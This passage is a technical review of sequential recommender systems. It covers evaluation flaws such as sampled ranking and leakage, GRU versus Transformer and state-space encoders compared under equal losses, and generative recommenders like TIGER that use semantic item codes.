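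Ludewig and Jannach had anticipated this point and reran their tests with a single, longer training period. The results were mostly the same, although GRU4Rec came first on the sports news data. Short training periods therefore probably explain only part of its losses.

Maher, Ngoy and colleagues later tested recommendation methods on four shop logs in *Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Approaches for Session-based Recommendation in E-Commerce* (2020). The newer neural models and the session-based neighbour methods both beat simpler baselines in most settings. Both did worse in long sessions where the visitor's interests shifted, and on items with little data.

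### Ranking against 100 items

SASRec's and BERT4Rec's developers ranked each true item against only 100 others. Such sampled metrics save computing time, but they can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a shop has 10,000 items and two models each face three test cases:

| | Ranks in the whole catalogue | Recall@10, full ranking | Typical ranks against 100 random items | Recall@10, sampled |
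|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 5,000 | 0.67 | 1, 1, 51 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 200, 300, 400 | 0 | 3, 4, 5 | about 1 |

A shop that shows ten recommendations would get nothing useful from model B, but the sampled test ranks it first. If 300 of the 10,000 items outrank the true one, only about three of them will appear in a random sample of 100. Recall@10 in this test is therefore closer to Recall@1,000 on the whole catalogue. Hidasi and Czapp calculated that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 still has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 against 100 random items.

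Krichene and Rendle (2020) analysed the problem mathematically, showed that sampled and full rankings of the same models can disagree, and proposed corrected metrics. Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, then checked whether it affected the models in current use. They trained four networks on five logs of reviews and ratings, and scored each network in three ways. These are the Recall@10 figures for MovieLens-1M:

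| Model | Whole catalogue | 100 items drawn by popularity | 100 items drawn uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.224 | 0.628 | 0.768 |
| NARM | 0.202 | 0.628 | 0.764 |
| SASRec | 0.185 | 0.656 | 0.798 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.160 | 0.663 | 0.763 |

When Dallmann and colleagues drew the 100 items by popularity, as Sun and colleagues had done, they reproduced the earlier result that BERT4Rec beats SASRec and SASRec beats the GRU. When they ranked the whole catalogue, the order reversed. Neither kind of sampling reproduced the full-catalogue order of the four models on any of the five logs. A larger sample did not reliably fix this, because on Amazon's beauty products the order was still changing when the sample held almost half of the 54,542 items. The full-catalogue results don't settle which network is best, because Dallmann and colleagues took their settings from earlier papers without retuning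 them.

Hidasi and Czapp found similar reversals on shop clicks. On a log from the e-commerce company Coveo, one model beat another by 8.1% in Recall@20 on the whole catalogue but trailed it by 4.7% against 100 sampled items. On Rees46, a larger shop log, a lead of 49.5% in Recall@1 became a deficit of 1.6%.

The time saved is hardly worth this. Hidasi and Czapp ranked all 172,756 items of the Rees46 catalogue for each of 887,369 test clicks in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. If a log is too large, they advise sampling the test users and still ranking every item for each one.

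### Training on the future

SASRec's and BERT4Rec's developers also used leave-one-out testing, which hides each user's last action and trains on the earlier ones. Users stop at different times, so the training data includes events that happened after some of the test events.

Suppose a shop starts selling a new shoe on 1 May. Anna clicks on a pair of socks that day, then on the new shoe, and never returns. In June, Ben and many others also go from the socks to the shoe, and they keep shopping until July. The test hides Anna's click on the shoe, but the June clicks are in the training data, and the model learns from them that the shoe follows the socks. A model running in the shop on 1 May would not have had the June clicks to learn from.

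Hidasi and Czapp measured the share of item-to-item moves in the test data that also occurred in the training data. On Rees46 and RetailRocket, the share was clearly higher with leave-one-out than when all the training data came before the test. On the Coveo log, which covers less than three weeks, the two shares were similar, since people's behaviour had little time to change. Leave-one-out is thus easier than predicting what users do next in a working shop. Some models may gain more than others from the leak of later data into training, but Hidasi and Czapp did not measure how often it changes which model ranks first.

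The remedy is to split the log at the same point in time for all users. Hidasi and Czapp train on events before the split and test on sessions that begin after it. Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, adapted this to long user histories. They place the split after 90% of all actions and train only on the actions before it. For each user who is active after the split, the model predicts the last action from all of that user's earlier ones.

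### Untuned baselines and faulty copies

A new model's lead also depends on how well its rivals were set up. Hidasi and Czapp's second paper of 2023, on third-party versions of GRU4Rec, gives an example. One public copy, KerasGRU4Rec, fixes the layer size, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network's values that training randomly switches off). It reached a Recall@20 of 0.315 on RetailRocket with these settings, and 0.394 when Hidasi and Czapp used tuned values and a different training algorithm. A new model that scored 0.35 would be 11% above the first result but 11% below the second.

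The problem extends beyond recurrent networks. Hidasi and Czapp recount that Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 recommendation algorithms from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple baselines outperformed six of the seven.

Errors in code can do more harm than poor settings. GRU4Rec's official program uses Theano, a software library that is no longer developed, so many researchers turned to copies written for newer libraries. Hidasi and Czapp examined six. They excluded the version in Microsoft's Recommenders collection because it was a different algorithm and too slow to rank even a small catalogue, and tested the other five on five logs of shopping sessions. The table shows how far each copy's Recall@20 fell below the official program's, with cross-entropy as the loss.

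| Copy | As published | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 2 to 23% | Not repaired |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 6 to 36% | 1 to 21% |
| Recpack | 9 to 51% | 6 to 42% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 43 to 94% | 32 to 49% |
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 79 to 91% | 37 to 62% |

"As published" includes the small corrections that some copies needed to run. The repairs fixed errors but did not add missing features, which account for much of the remaining loss. GRU4REC-pytorch, for instance, applied the softmax twice and reset the hidden state at the wrong times. GRU4Rec_Tensorflow treated the dropout rate as the share of values to keep, so setting it to 10% dropped 90% of them.

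Some copies were also very slow. One pass through the Rees46 log took the official program about 6 minutes and KerasGRU4Rec 34 hours.

Hidasi created GRU4Rec and has an interest in its reputation, but he and Czapp published their code and the list of errors. They tuned the settings on the official program and then applied them to the copies. This may have put the copies at some disadvantage, though far too little to explain a loss of 80 or 90%.

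The damage to the literature is harder to estimate, because most papers do not name the version of a baseline they used. Faulty copies cannot explain the neighbour methods' success in 2017 and 2018, since Jannach and Ludewig used the official program both times. Tan and colleagues had published scores for an improved GRU that were slightly above those of Jannach and Ludewig's combined method. No code was available for the improved GRU, so Jannach and Ludewig rebuilt it from the paper, but they could not reproduce its results.

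### Logs with little order in them

A sequence model can show an advantage only on data in which order matters. Many of the standard logs record reviews and ratings, and people may review a product long after buying it.

Klenitskiy and colleagues tested 15 logs, most chosen because they were popular in 130 conference papers from 2019 to 2023. They trained SASRec and GRU4Rec on the histories in their true order, then shuffled the histories of the test users. In the running example, a model that should predict the shoelaces might receive "bottle, shoe B, shoe A, socks, shoe B" instead of the real sequence. The models' accuracy should drop if order matters. The table shows the change in NDCG@10 for eight of the logs.

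| Log | Share of papers using it | SASRec | GRU4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 19% | +5% | −7% |
| RetailRocket (shop clicks) | 8% | −2% | −5% |
| Gowalla (visits to places) | 9% | −8% | −2% |
| Steam (game reviews) | 10% | −12% | −9% |
| 2015 shop log | 12% | −27% | −34% |
| Amazon Beauty (reviews) | 35% | −43% | −26% |
| MovieLens-20M (film ratings) | 11% | −61% | −67% |
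| 30Music (listening) | 4% | −92% | −96% |

Klenitskiy and colleagues conclude that Yelp, RetailRocket, Gowalla, Steam and Foursquare, another log of visits to places, have little sequential structure. The models were not trained on shuffled histories, so a drop shows that a trained model relies on order, not that a model trained on unordered data would do as badly. The drop also depends on how researchers filter a log. When Klenitskiy and colleagues kept users with very short histories, SASRec's drop on Amazon's game reviews shrank from 38% to 6%.

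Hidasi and Czapp instead replaced the GRU in GRU4Rec with a plain layer that carries no state from one click to the next, and tuned both versions. The change reduced Recall@5 by less than 1% on Amazon Beauty and by 15% on RetailRocket. Shuffling, by contrast, caused a large drop on Beauty and almost none on RetailRocket.

The two tests probably measure different things. Removing the GRU takes away the earlier clicks, while shuffling keeps every click but usually changes which one comes last. On RetailRocket, earlier clicks may be useful whatever their order, while on Beauty the latest review may carry most of the information. If so, learning long ordered patterns would not help a model on either log.

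Even a strong pattern in the order of actions can be an artefact. The timestamps in the Amazon and Steam logs give only the day, and a third of the actions in Amazon Beauty share their timestamp with another action by the same user, so the logs don't show which came first.

MovieLens-10M has many such ties as well, and the file lists each user's ratings by film number. Suppose one person rated films 3, 1 and 2 in that order and another rated 2, 3 and 1, all with tied timestamps. Sorting by time leaves both in the file's order of 1, 2, 3. A model can learn this order, although neither person followed it. Removing the GRU cut Recall@5 on this log by 26%, the largest drop of the seven logs Hidasi and Czapp tested, and they attribute the pattern to the sorting. This could also inflate the large drop on MovieLens-20M, which comes from the same site.

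By 2024 the remedies were well known: ranking the whole catalogue, splitting the log by time, tuning every baseline and checking the data for sequential order. Hidasi and Czapp had also released corrected versions of GRU4Rec for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two libraries that most of the faulty copies used. It is less clear how many papers from 2025 and 2026 follow this advice. Researchers were still studying sampling in 2025, when they presented a study at the RecSys conference of how reliable the different strategies are. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) cites that study alongside the earlier critiques of data leakage.

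## GRU, LSTM and Transformer encoders under equal conditions, 2022 to 2026

GRU4Rec, SASRec and BERT4Rec differ in their encoders, losses, training tasks and default training times, so even a sound test that puts one of them ahead doesn't show which difference was responsible. From 2022, several research teams varied these separately and found that the choice of loss usually changed the results more than the choice of encoder.

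### Undertrained BERT4Rec models

In *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, Petrov and Macdonald collected 134 comparisons of BERT4Rec with SASRec from 40 peer-reviewed papers. BERT4Rec did better on every metric in 86 of them and SASRec in 32, and the other 16 gave mixed results. Some of the variation was between datasets, as BERT4Rec won seven of eight comparisons on MovieLens-20M and lost all five on Amazon's toy reviews. Results also varied within a single dataset. On Amazon Beauty, where Sun and colleagues had reported a clear lead for BERT4Rec, 7 of 19 comparisons did not show one.

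Petrov and Macdonald then ran four BERT4Rec programs with their default settings, including one they wrote themselves. These are the results on MovieLens-1M, ranked against the whole catalogue:

| Program | NDCG@10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.108 | 5 minutes |
| BERT4Rec, RecBole library | 0.055 | 5.7 hours |
| BERT4Rec, official program | 0.081 | 44 minutes |
| BERT4Rec-VAE | 0.131 | 18 minutes |
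| BERT4Rec, Petrov and Macdonald | 0.152 | 48 minutes |

The official program stops after 400,000 training steps by default. It needed almost 11 hours of training to reach the published Recall@10 and 21 hours, about 30 times the default training time, to reach the published NDCG@10. Anyone who ran it with the default settings got about half the accuracy it could reach, which made it an easy baseline to beat.

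BERT4Rec probably trains slowly in part because it learns only from predicting hidden items. If a fifth of a 200-item history is hidden, each pass trains it on 40 predictions, while SASRec trains on 199.

Petrov and Macdonald found that the best BERT4Rec implementation beat SASRec on all four logs they tested, and concluded that a fully trained BERT4Rec is the better model. But they trained SASRec with its 2018 loss, which uses one random negative, and BERT4Rec with its own loss, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the encoder from that of the loss.

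### One loss for every encoder

Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023) removed this difference in *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*. They trained SASRec once with its original loss and once with the loss BERT4Rec uses, cross-entropy over the whole catalogue. Their GRU4Rec used the same code with a standard GRU layer in place of the attention blocks, and was also trained with full cross-entropy. They held out each user's last action and ranked every item. The table gives NDCG@10. The last two columns show how much SASRec gained from cross-entropy and how far it led the GRU when both used it.

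| Log | SASRec, one negative | GRU4Rec, full | BERT4Rec, full | SASRec, full | Gain from the loss | Lead over the GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1341 | 0.1648 | 0.1537 | 0.1821 | 36% | 10% |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.1067 | 0.1730 | 0.1703 | 0.1833 | 72% | 6% |
| Steam | 0.0506 | 0.0610 | 0.0662 | 0.0641 | 27% | 5% |
| Yelp | 0.0115 | 0.0216 | 0.0223 | 0.0246 | 114% | 14% |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.0126 | 0.0163 | 0.0187 | 0.0327 | 160% | 101% |

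On all five logs, the loss function made more difference than the encoder. The GRU trained with full cross-entropy beat the original SASRec on every log, reversing the order Kang and McAuley reported in 2018.

The original loss performs worse because it uses a single random negative, which is rarely a hard one. If 50 of the 54,542 items in Amazon Beauty outrank the true item, a random draw picks one of them about once in 1,100 tries. A sample of 3,000 negatives contains at least one of them about 94% of the time. Klenitskiy and Vasilev also trained SASRec with 3,000 sampled negatives, and it did slightly better than with the full catalogue on three logs and slightly worse on the other two. They suggest that about 1,000 negatives are usually enough.

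Sampling changes the loss as well as the computation it takes. In *gSASRec*, Petrov and Macdonald point out that leaving items out of the softmax shrinks its denominator, so the true item's probability is too high. In the three-item shop with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top item has a probability of 0.67. If the sample leaves out the second item, that probability rises to 0.88.

Beauty is the only log where the choice of encoder mattered almost as much as the choice of loss, and the GRU scored half as high as SASRec. One possible reason is that the latest item, which seems to matter most on Beauty, reaches SASRec's output through the residual connections, while a plain GRU layer has to pass it through its gates. Klenitskiy and Vasilev did not test this explanation.

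SASRec beat BERT4Rec on four logs and trailed it by 3% on Steam. Both models used the same loss, unlike in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction, because BERT4Rec also trains on hidden items and SASRec on the next item. Two settings may have lowered BERT4Rec's scores. Klenitskiy and Vasilev hid 20% of the items on every log, although Sun and colleagues had found 60% best for beauty products. On MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec reached its best validation score in pass 197 of a maximum of 200, so it may still have been improving. The GRU's best pass on that log was the 90th of 100, so its deficit there may also be overstated.

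Two other studies support the finding about the loss. *Improving Sequential Recommendation Models with an Enhanced Loss Function* (2023) combines the strengths of existing losses in a new one that improves both GRU4Rec and SASRec. With it, SASRec beat BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M and Beauty and roughly matched it on MovieLens-20M and Steam. In *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders with Collaborative Tokenization* (2025), cross-entropy raised SASRec's Recall@10 on three logs, from 5.5% to 8.7%, from 3.8% to 5.5% and from 5.9% to 8.8%.

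### Small models and large ones

Betello, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducible Analysis of Sequential Recommender Systems*, also used one loss for all models, but chose SASRec's binary cross-entropy. They trained each model for 400 epochs with 50-dimensional item embeddings. The figures are NDCG@10.

| Log | GRU4Rec | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.374 | 0.335 | 0.308 |
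| MovieLens-1M | 0.561 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.738 |
| Foursquare, New York | 0.641 | 0.615 | 0.669 |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | 0.626 | 0.690 | 0.672 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.682 | 0.665 | 0.683 |

The GRU beat SASRec on five of the six logs. But these scores are far higher than Klenitskiy and Vasilev's, with 0.561 against 0.165 for the GRU on MovieLens-1M. The likely reason is that Betello and colleagues ranked the true item against only a sample of other items. They mention a fixed number of negative items for each test case but don't give the number. Their Recall@10 scores on MovieLens-1M were 0.788 for the GRU, 0.761 for SASRec and 0.752 for BERT4Rec. These are close to the scores that Dallmann and colleagues obtained against 100 random items, and far above those they obtained on the whole catalogue. Since sampling can change which model leads, a gap of a few points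 in this table is weak evidence that one model is better. The Beauty log is also unusually small, with 1,274 users against 40,226 in Klenitskiy and Vasilev's version.

The effect of embedding size is probably more reliable, because it comes from comparing each model with itself. Betello and colleagues varied the item embeddings from 32 to 512 dimensions. SASRec and BERT4Rec improved clearly as the embeddings grew, while the GRU changed little. SASRec was the best model at the largest size, but the Transformers also gained more weights than the GRU, so the comparison at 512 is between larger Transformers and a smaller GRU.

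NARM did much worse than GRU4Rec, scoring 0.240 on MovieLens-1M, although it adds attention to a GRU. Betello and colleagues attribute this to how they trained NARM, which was to predict only the last item of each user's history. That gives 6,040 predictions per pass over MovieLens-1M, one per user, while the other models learned from many positions in each history and so made hundreds of thousands of predictions. Li, Ren and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2017 by training on every prefix of a session.

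### Tuning every model and moving the test

Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, tuned their models more thoroughly. On eight logs, they trained SASRec and BERT4Rec in 108 configurations each and GRU4Rec in 104, using full cross-entropy loss for SASRec and GRU4Rec. GRU4Rec had up to 512 units and four layers, and the Transformers had up to 256 units and three blocks. The researchers ranked the whole catalogue in every test.

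SASRec was the strongest model on average, while the GRU was often near the bottom, together with a nearest-neighbour method that uses no neural network. But the order shifted with the choice of test. Gusak and colleagues split each log after 90% of its actions and tried several ways of testing on the later actions. On MovieLens-1M, SASRec ranked first when the models predicted each later action in turn, but last when they had to predict all of a user's later actions at once, as an unordered set. Gusak and colleagues advise against using the second task, which is not next-item prediction, to choose a next-item model.

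The researchers consider predicting each later action in turn the closest match to a working service, and they measured how well simpler tests reproduce its ranking of model configurations. Leave-one-out testing had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 with this method, meaning that the two would put a random pair of configurations in the same order about 85% of the time. Predicting only each user's last action after the split had a correlation of 0.83, or about 91% agreement. Of the 75 conference papers they reviewed from 2022 to 2024, 77% used leave-one-out.

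Recent data could matter more than any of these choices. Gusak and colleagues set aside the latest part of the training period to choose the best configuration. When they retrained SASRec on Beauty with that part included, its NDCG@10 rose from 0.022 to 0.040. This 82% gain is larger than most of the differences between encoders in Klenitskiy and Vasilev's test.

The order was the same in 2026. Zhu and Zhang (2026) built their method on all three models with cross-entropy in *Break the Optimization Barrier of LLM-Enhanced Recommenders*. The method initializes each item's embedding from a language model's representation of its text, adjusted to reflect which items follow one another in users' histories. The table gives NDCG@10.

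| Log | GRU4Rec | BERT4Rec | SASRec | GRU4Rec with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.0176 | 0.0202 | 0.0210 | 0.0211 |
| Amazon Sports | 0.0084 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.0805 | 0.0852 | 0.0883 | 0.0868 |

SASRec led the GRU by 10 to 19%. Better starting embeddings improved results almost as much as replacing the GRU with SASRec would have. They also helped SASRec, so it kept its lead when both models had them.

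### Few event types, short histories

In all of these tests, the model predicts the next item from a catalogue of thousands. *Abacus* (Castro, Betlei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the advertising company Criteo in which the model predicts whether a person will buy anything in a later period. The two logs record only the type and time of each event, such as a click or an addition to the basket. One is from the Chinese shop Taobao and has four event types, and the other is private and has nine.

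The experiment compared a GRU with a BERT-style Transformer, using the same tuning budget for both. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer, so guessing scores 0.5. Each figure is the average of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Log and training | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao, no pretraining | 0.642 ± 0.003 | 0.608 ± 0.038 |
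| Taobao, best pretraining | 0.644 ± 0.001 | 0.641 ± 0.002 |
| Private log, no pretraining | 0.709 ± 0.015 | 0.718 ± 0.022 |
| Private log, best pretraining | 0.753 ± 0.004 | 0.740 ± 0.019 |

Without pretraining, the GRU led on Taobao, and the Transformer's results varied widely from run to run. On the private log, the Transformer led by 0.008, which was less than the variation between runs. Each model did best with pretraining that combined several tasks, including estimating what share of a person's events belonged to each type. With this pretraining, the Transformer nearly caught up with the GRU on Taobao.

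Castro and colleagues explain that histories of at most 100 events with about ten types give attention little information to use, and that the Transformer's extra capacity makes it likely to overfit. Their networks also encoded each history as a vector of only eight numbers, and the results of Betello and colleagues suggest that small widths hurt Transformers most.

### The missing LSTM

Klenitskiy and Vasilev, Betello and colleagues, Gusak and colleagues, Zhu and Zhang, and Castro and colleagues all used a GRU as their recurrent encoder. None of them tested an LSTM, so there is no direct comparison in these studies of the two units on several action logs with one loss and equal tuning. The case for the GRU on action logs therefore still rests largely on the remark that Hidasi and colleagues made in 2015 without figures. Castro and colleagues note that early models of user behaviour in display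 advertising relied on LSTMs.

The GRU's smaller size is a weak argument for it. With 50-number item embeddings and 100 units, a GRU has 45,300 weights and an LSTM has 60,400. The embedding table for the shop log that Hidasi and colleagues used holds about 1.9 million numbers, so switching to an LSTM would enlarge the model by less than 1%. The two units also performed about equally well in Chung and colleagues' tests on music and speech, so a large difference on clicks would be surprising, though these studies can't rule one out.

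### Linear recurrence and state-space encoders

A GRU has to process clicks one after another because each state passes through a $\tanh$ and gates that depend on the previous state. *Behavior-Dependent Linear Recurrent Units for Efficient Sequential Recommendation* (2024) sets out the alternative, a recurrence that is linear in the state:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t + D x_t$$

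A computer can split this calculation across processors. Suppose each state is a single number, $A = 0.5$, $B = 1$, and the inputs are 4, 2, 6 and 1. One processor working in order gets states of 4, 4, 8 and 5. Two processors can instead take two inputs each, starting from zero. The first gets 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 and the second gets 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4. Two steps of decay multiply the first result by 0.25. Adding the second gives 0.25 × 4 + 4 = 5, the same final state. This works because the effects of separate inputs add up, which they would not if each step applied a $\tanh$. With enough processors, the number of parallel rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

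*Linear Recurrent Units for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) applied linear recurrent units to action logs in a model named LRURec. On MovieLens-1M, LRURec reached a higher Recall@10 than GRU4Rec and SASRec in less training time. Like a GRU, it can update a prediction using only its stored state and the new action.

The drawback is that $A$ and $B$ are the same for every action, so the network can't ignore an accidental click. A state-space model is a closely related linear recurrence that starts from an equation in continuous time and converts it into steps of size $\Delta$. Mamba, a state-space model that first became popular for language, computes $\Delta$ from the current input. If the continuous decay rate is 1, the share of the old state that survives a step is $e^{-\Delta}$, so a step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the memory and a step of 2 keeps 14%. The step size therefore works much like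 the LSTM's forget gate, but it doesn't depend on the previous state as the gate does, so the recurrence stays linear in the state and can still run in parallel.

Test results for Mamba4Rec, which uses Mamba in place of attention, are inconsistent. *Exploring Applications of State Space Models and Advanced Training Techniques* (Baderko, Kulibaba and colleagues, 2024) reports an NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M of 0.178 for Mamba4Rec and 0.117 for SASRec. SASRec scored higher on Amazon's video game reviews, 0.073 to 0.062, and the two tied at 0.028 on beauty products. *Hyena Operator for Fast Sequential Recommendation* (2026), whose own model uses long convolutions, includes both as baselines and reports almost the same score for them on MovieLens-1M, 0.183 for SASRec and 0.182 for Mamba4Rec.

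The two studies differ almost entirely in their SASRec scores. Klenitskiy and Vasilev's SASRec scored 0.134 with one negative and 0.182 with full cross-entropy. Baderko and colleagues do not state their loss, but their SASRec scored 0.117 and looks undertrained or badly matched with its loss. Mamba's large lead on that log is therefore probably not due to the encoder.

Mamba's advantage seems to appear with longer histories. On XLong, where histories are very long, *Hyena Operator for Fast Sequential Recommendation* reports an NDCG@10 of 0.354 for Mamba4Rec and 0.310 for SASRec, a 14% lead. *Mamba for Scalable and Efficient Personalized Recommendations* (2024) cites experiments with MaTrRec, which places a Transformer block after a Mamba block. In those experiments, Mamba alone had lower recall on short sequences. *SIGMA* (2024) addresses this weakness by adding a GRU to Mamba. Removing the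 GRU reduced performance least on MovieLens-1M, which has the longest histories of the datasets tested.

### What each condition favours

Longer user histories do not consistently favour Transformers over GRUs, even though attention should help most when there is more history to search. SASRec, a Transformer, beat the GRU by 101% on Beauty, with about 9 actions per user, but by only 6 to 10% on the two MovieLens logs, with about 150. Betello and colleagues found that both models improved as they read more of the history, up to 200 actions. For far longer histories, state-space encoders seem to do better, though the evidence comes mainly from one log.

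Data size has no clear effect either. Castro and colleagues' results on Taobao fit the common expectation that Transformers need more data than recurrent networks, but in Klenitskiy and Vasilev's comparison, SASRec had its largest lead on Beauty, the smallest of their five logs. The logs also differ in catalogue size, history length and user behaviour, so neither study isolates the effect of data size.

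Vector size is a better guide to choosing a model. Transformers do better with large vectors, and a service limited to small ones loses little by using a GRU. Betello and colleagues also found that training SASRec and BERT4Rec generally emitted more carbon than training the GRU. They judged SASRec with 256 numbers per item the best compromise between accuracy and emissions.

The large advantage in training speed that Kang and McAuley measured for SASRec has mostly disappeared. On MovieLens-1M, Klenitskiy and Vasilev's total training times work out to 6 to 7 seconds per pass over the data for both the GRU and SASRec with full cross-entropy. Their GRU uses a standard library layer to process whole histories at once, instead of updating its weights after every click. SASRec had the shorter total training time on three datasets and the GRU on two. BERT4Rec was the slowest model on all five, taking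 1.5 to 7 times as long as SASRec with the same loss.

Recurrent and state-space encoders need less computation to serve than Transformers, but the size of the advantage depends on the number of items in the catalogue. With vectors of 64 numbers, a GRU needs about 25,000 multiplications to process one new click, while a two-block SASRec that reprocesses 200 actions needs about 18 million. Both must then score every item in the catalogue. For the 54,542 items in the Beauty dataset, scoring takes 3.5 million multiplications, so SASRec needs about six times as many in total. For a million items, scoring takes 64 million, and SASRec needs only about 28% more in total.

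Baderko and colleagues timed the models on a GPU and found Mamba4Rec 15 to 64 times faster than SASRec per user. But SASRec took about as long on the beauty log as on MovieLens-1M, although the beauty log's histories are much shorter. Much of that time was probably fixed program overhead rather than attention.

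## Models that generate the next item piece by piece, 2022 to 2026

GRU4Rec, SASRec and Mamba4Rec all score every item in the catalogue, which a graphics processor can easily do for a million items. The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou has on the order of a billion videos. Its recommender must answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second, according to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). If each video had a vector of 64 numbers, the vectors would fill 256 gigabytes, and scoring every video for one request would take 64 billion multiplications. Training with full cross-entropy would be even harder.

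Large services therefore work in stages. A retrieval model picks candidates with an approximate search that examines only part of the catalogue, and slower models then rank them. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that each stage limits the next, since a ranking model cannot recommend a video that retrieval missed.

Generative recommenders generate an item's code one piece at a time instead of searching for the item. The code, called a semantic ID, is short and derived from the item's content. Kuaishou's codes have three pieces with 8,192 possible values each, which allows about 550 billion combinations. A model that keeps the best 128 partial codes at each step computes 8,192 scores for the first piece and 128 × 8,192 for each of the other two, about 2.1 million in all. Training also takes less compute because the softmax covers only 8,192 values at a time, so the model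 can use exact cross-entropy without sampling negatives.

### TIGER gives each item a code

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) brought an idea from document search to recommendation. A 2022 search model had learned to generate the identifier of the document that answers a query. The paper's system, TIGER, has two parts. The first assigns codes to items, and the second, a Transformer trained afterwards, predicts codes.

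To assign a code, TIGER puts an item's title, price, brand and category into a sentence. A pretrained text network turns the sentence into 768 numbers, and a smaller network compresses these to 32. Residual quantisation then approximates the 32 numbers with a sum of vectors from fixed lists called codebooks. It picks the closest vector from the first codebook, subtracts it, picks the vector closest to the remainder from the second codebook, and so on. The positions of the chosen vectors in the codebooks form the code.

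The procedure is easy to follow with vectors of two numbers and two codebooks of three entries.

| Entry | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (−1, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−3, −2) | (0, −1) |

Suppose the content vector of shoe B is (3.2, 1.4). Its distances from the three entries of the first codebook are 0.89, 3.58 and 7.07. The first entry is nearest, so the first piece of the code is 1. Subtracting that entry, (4, 1), leaves a residual of (−0.8, 0.4). The residual is 1.30, 0.22 and 1.61 from the entries of the second codebook, so the second piece is 2 and the semantic ID is 1-2. The two chosen entries add up to (3, 1.5), which is 0.22 from the original vector, compared with 0.89 after the first step.

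| Item | Content vector | First piece | Residual | Second piece | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoe A | (4.4, 1.6) | 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 1-1 |
| shoe B | (3.2, 1.4) | 1 | (−0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 1-2 |
| socks | (0.1, 1.9) | 2 | (0.1, −1.1) | 3 | 2-3 |

The two shoes share their first piece, so whatever the Transformer learns about codes beginning with 1 applies to both. Among Amazon's beauty products, Rajput and colleagues found that the first piece roughly separated hair products from make-up and skin care, and that the second piece divided these groups further.

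TIGER learns its codebooks together with the compressing network and a second network that tries to rebuild the text embedding from the code. This arrangement is an RQ-VAE, short for residual-quantised variational autoencoder. Its loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \sum_{d} \left( \lVert \text{sg}[r_d] - e_d \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert r_d - \text{sg}[e_d] \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $x$ is the text embedding, $\hat x$ is its reconstruction, $r_d$ is the residual at level $d$, and $e_d$ is the codebook vector chosen for that residual. Training treats quantities marked sg as fixed. The first term rewards codes that preserve the text's content, the second moves codebook vectors towards the residuals, and the third, with $\beta = 0.25$, keeps the residuals close to the codebook vectors.

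Different items can end up with the same code. A third shoe at (3.1, 1.5) would also get 1-2. TIGER tells such items apart by adding a last number, giving 1-2-0 and 1-2-1. Items with a unique code get a 0. The real system uses three codebooks of 256 entries, so every item has four pieces, including the extra number. The Transformer needs vectors for only 1,024 code values, however many items the shop sells.

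### Reading codes and writing the next one

The Transformer has an encoder and a decoder of four layers each, about 13 million weights in total. The encoder reads a token for the user, followed by the codes of up to 20 past items. The five clicks of the running example would enter as 20 code pieces. The decoder then writes the four pieces of the next item's code, and each piece depends on the ones before it:

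$$p(\text{item} \mid \text{history}) = \prod_{l=1}^{4} p(c_l \mid \text{history}, c_1, \dots, c_{l-1})$$

This design is the 2014 encoder-decoder with a Transformer in place of the two LSTMs, and its output is the code for a single item instead of a sentence. Beam search keeps several partial sequences, as it does in translation, and produces a list of complete codes. The items are then ranked by the probabilities of their codes.

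Most possible codes belong to no item. Four pieces with 256 possible values each allow about 4.3 billion combinations, but each of the three Amazon logs in the TIGER experiments has only between 11,924 and 18,357 items. Rajput and colleagues let the decoder write any code and discarded the invalid ones. Later systems often restrict the search with a trie, a tree of the beginnings of all valid codes. In the small example, the trie would allow 1 or 2 after an initial 1 and block 3, because no item has the code 1-3.

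### TIGER against SASRec

Rajput and colleagues held out each user's last review and ranked the whole catalogue. The figures are NDCG@10.

| Log | SASRec | TIGER | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.0318 | 0.0384 | 21% |
| Amazon Sports | 0.0192 | 0.0225 | 17% |
| Amazon Toys | 0.0374 | 0.0432 | 16% |

TIGER's performance depended heavily on the content of the codes. When Rajput and colleagues gave items random codes, its score on Beauty fell to 0.0250, below SASRec's. With codes made by a simple hash of the text embedding, it scored 0.0309.

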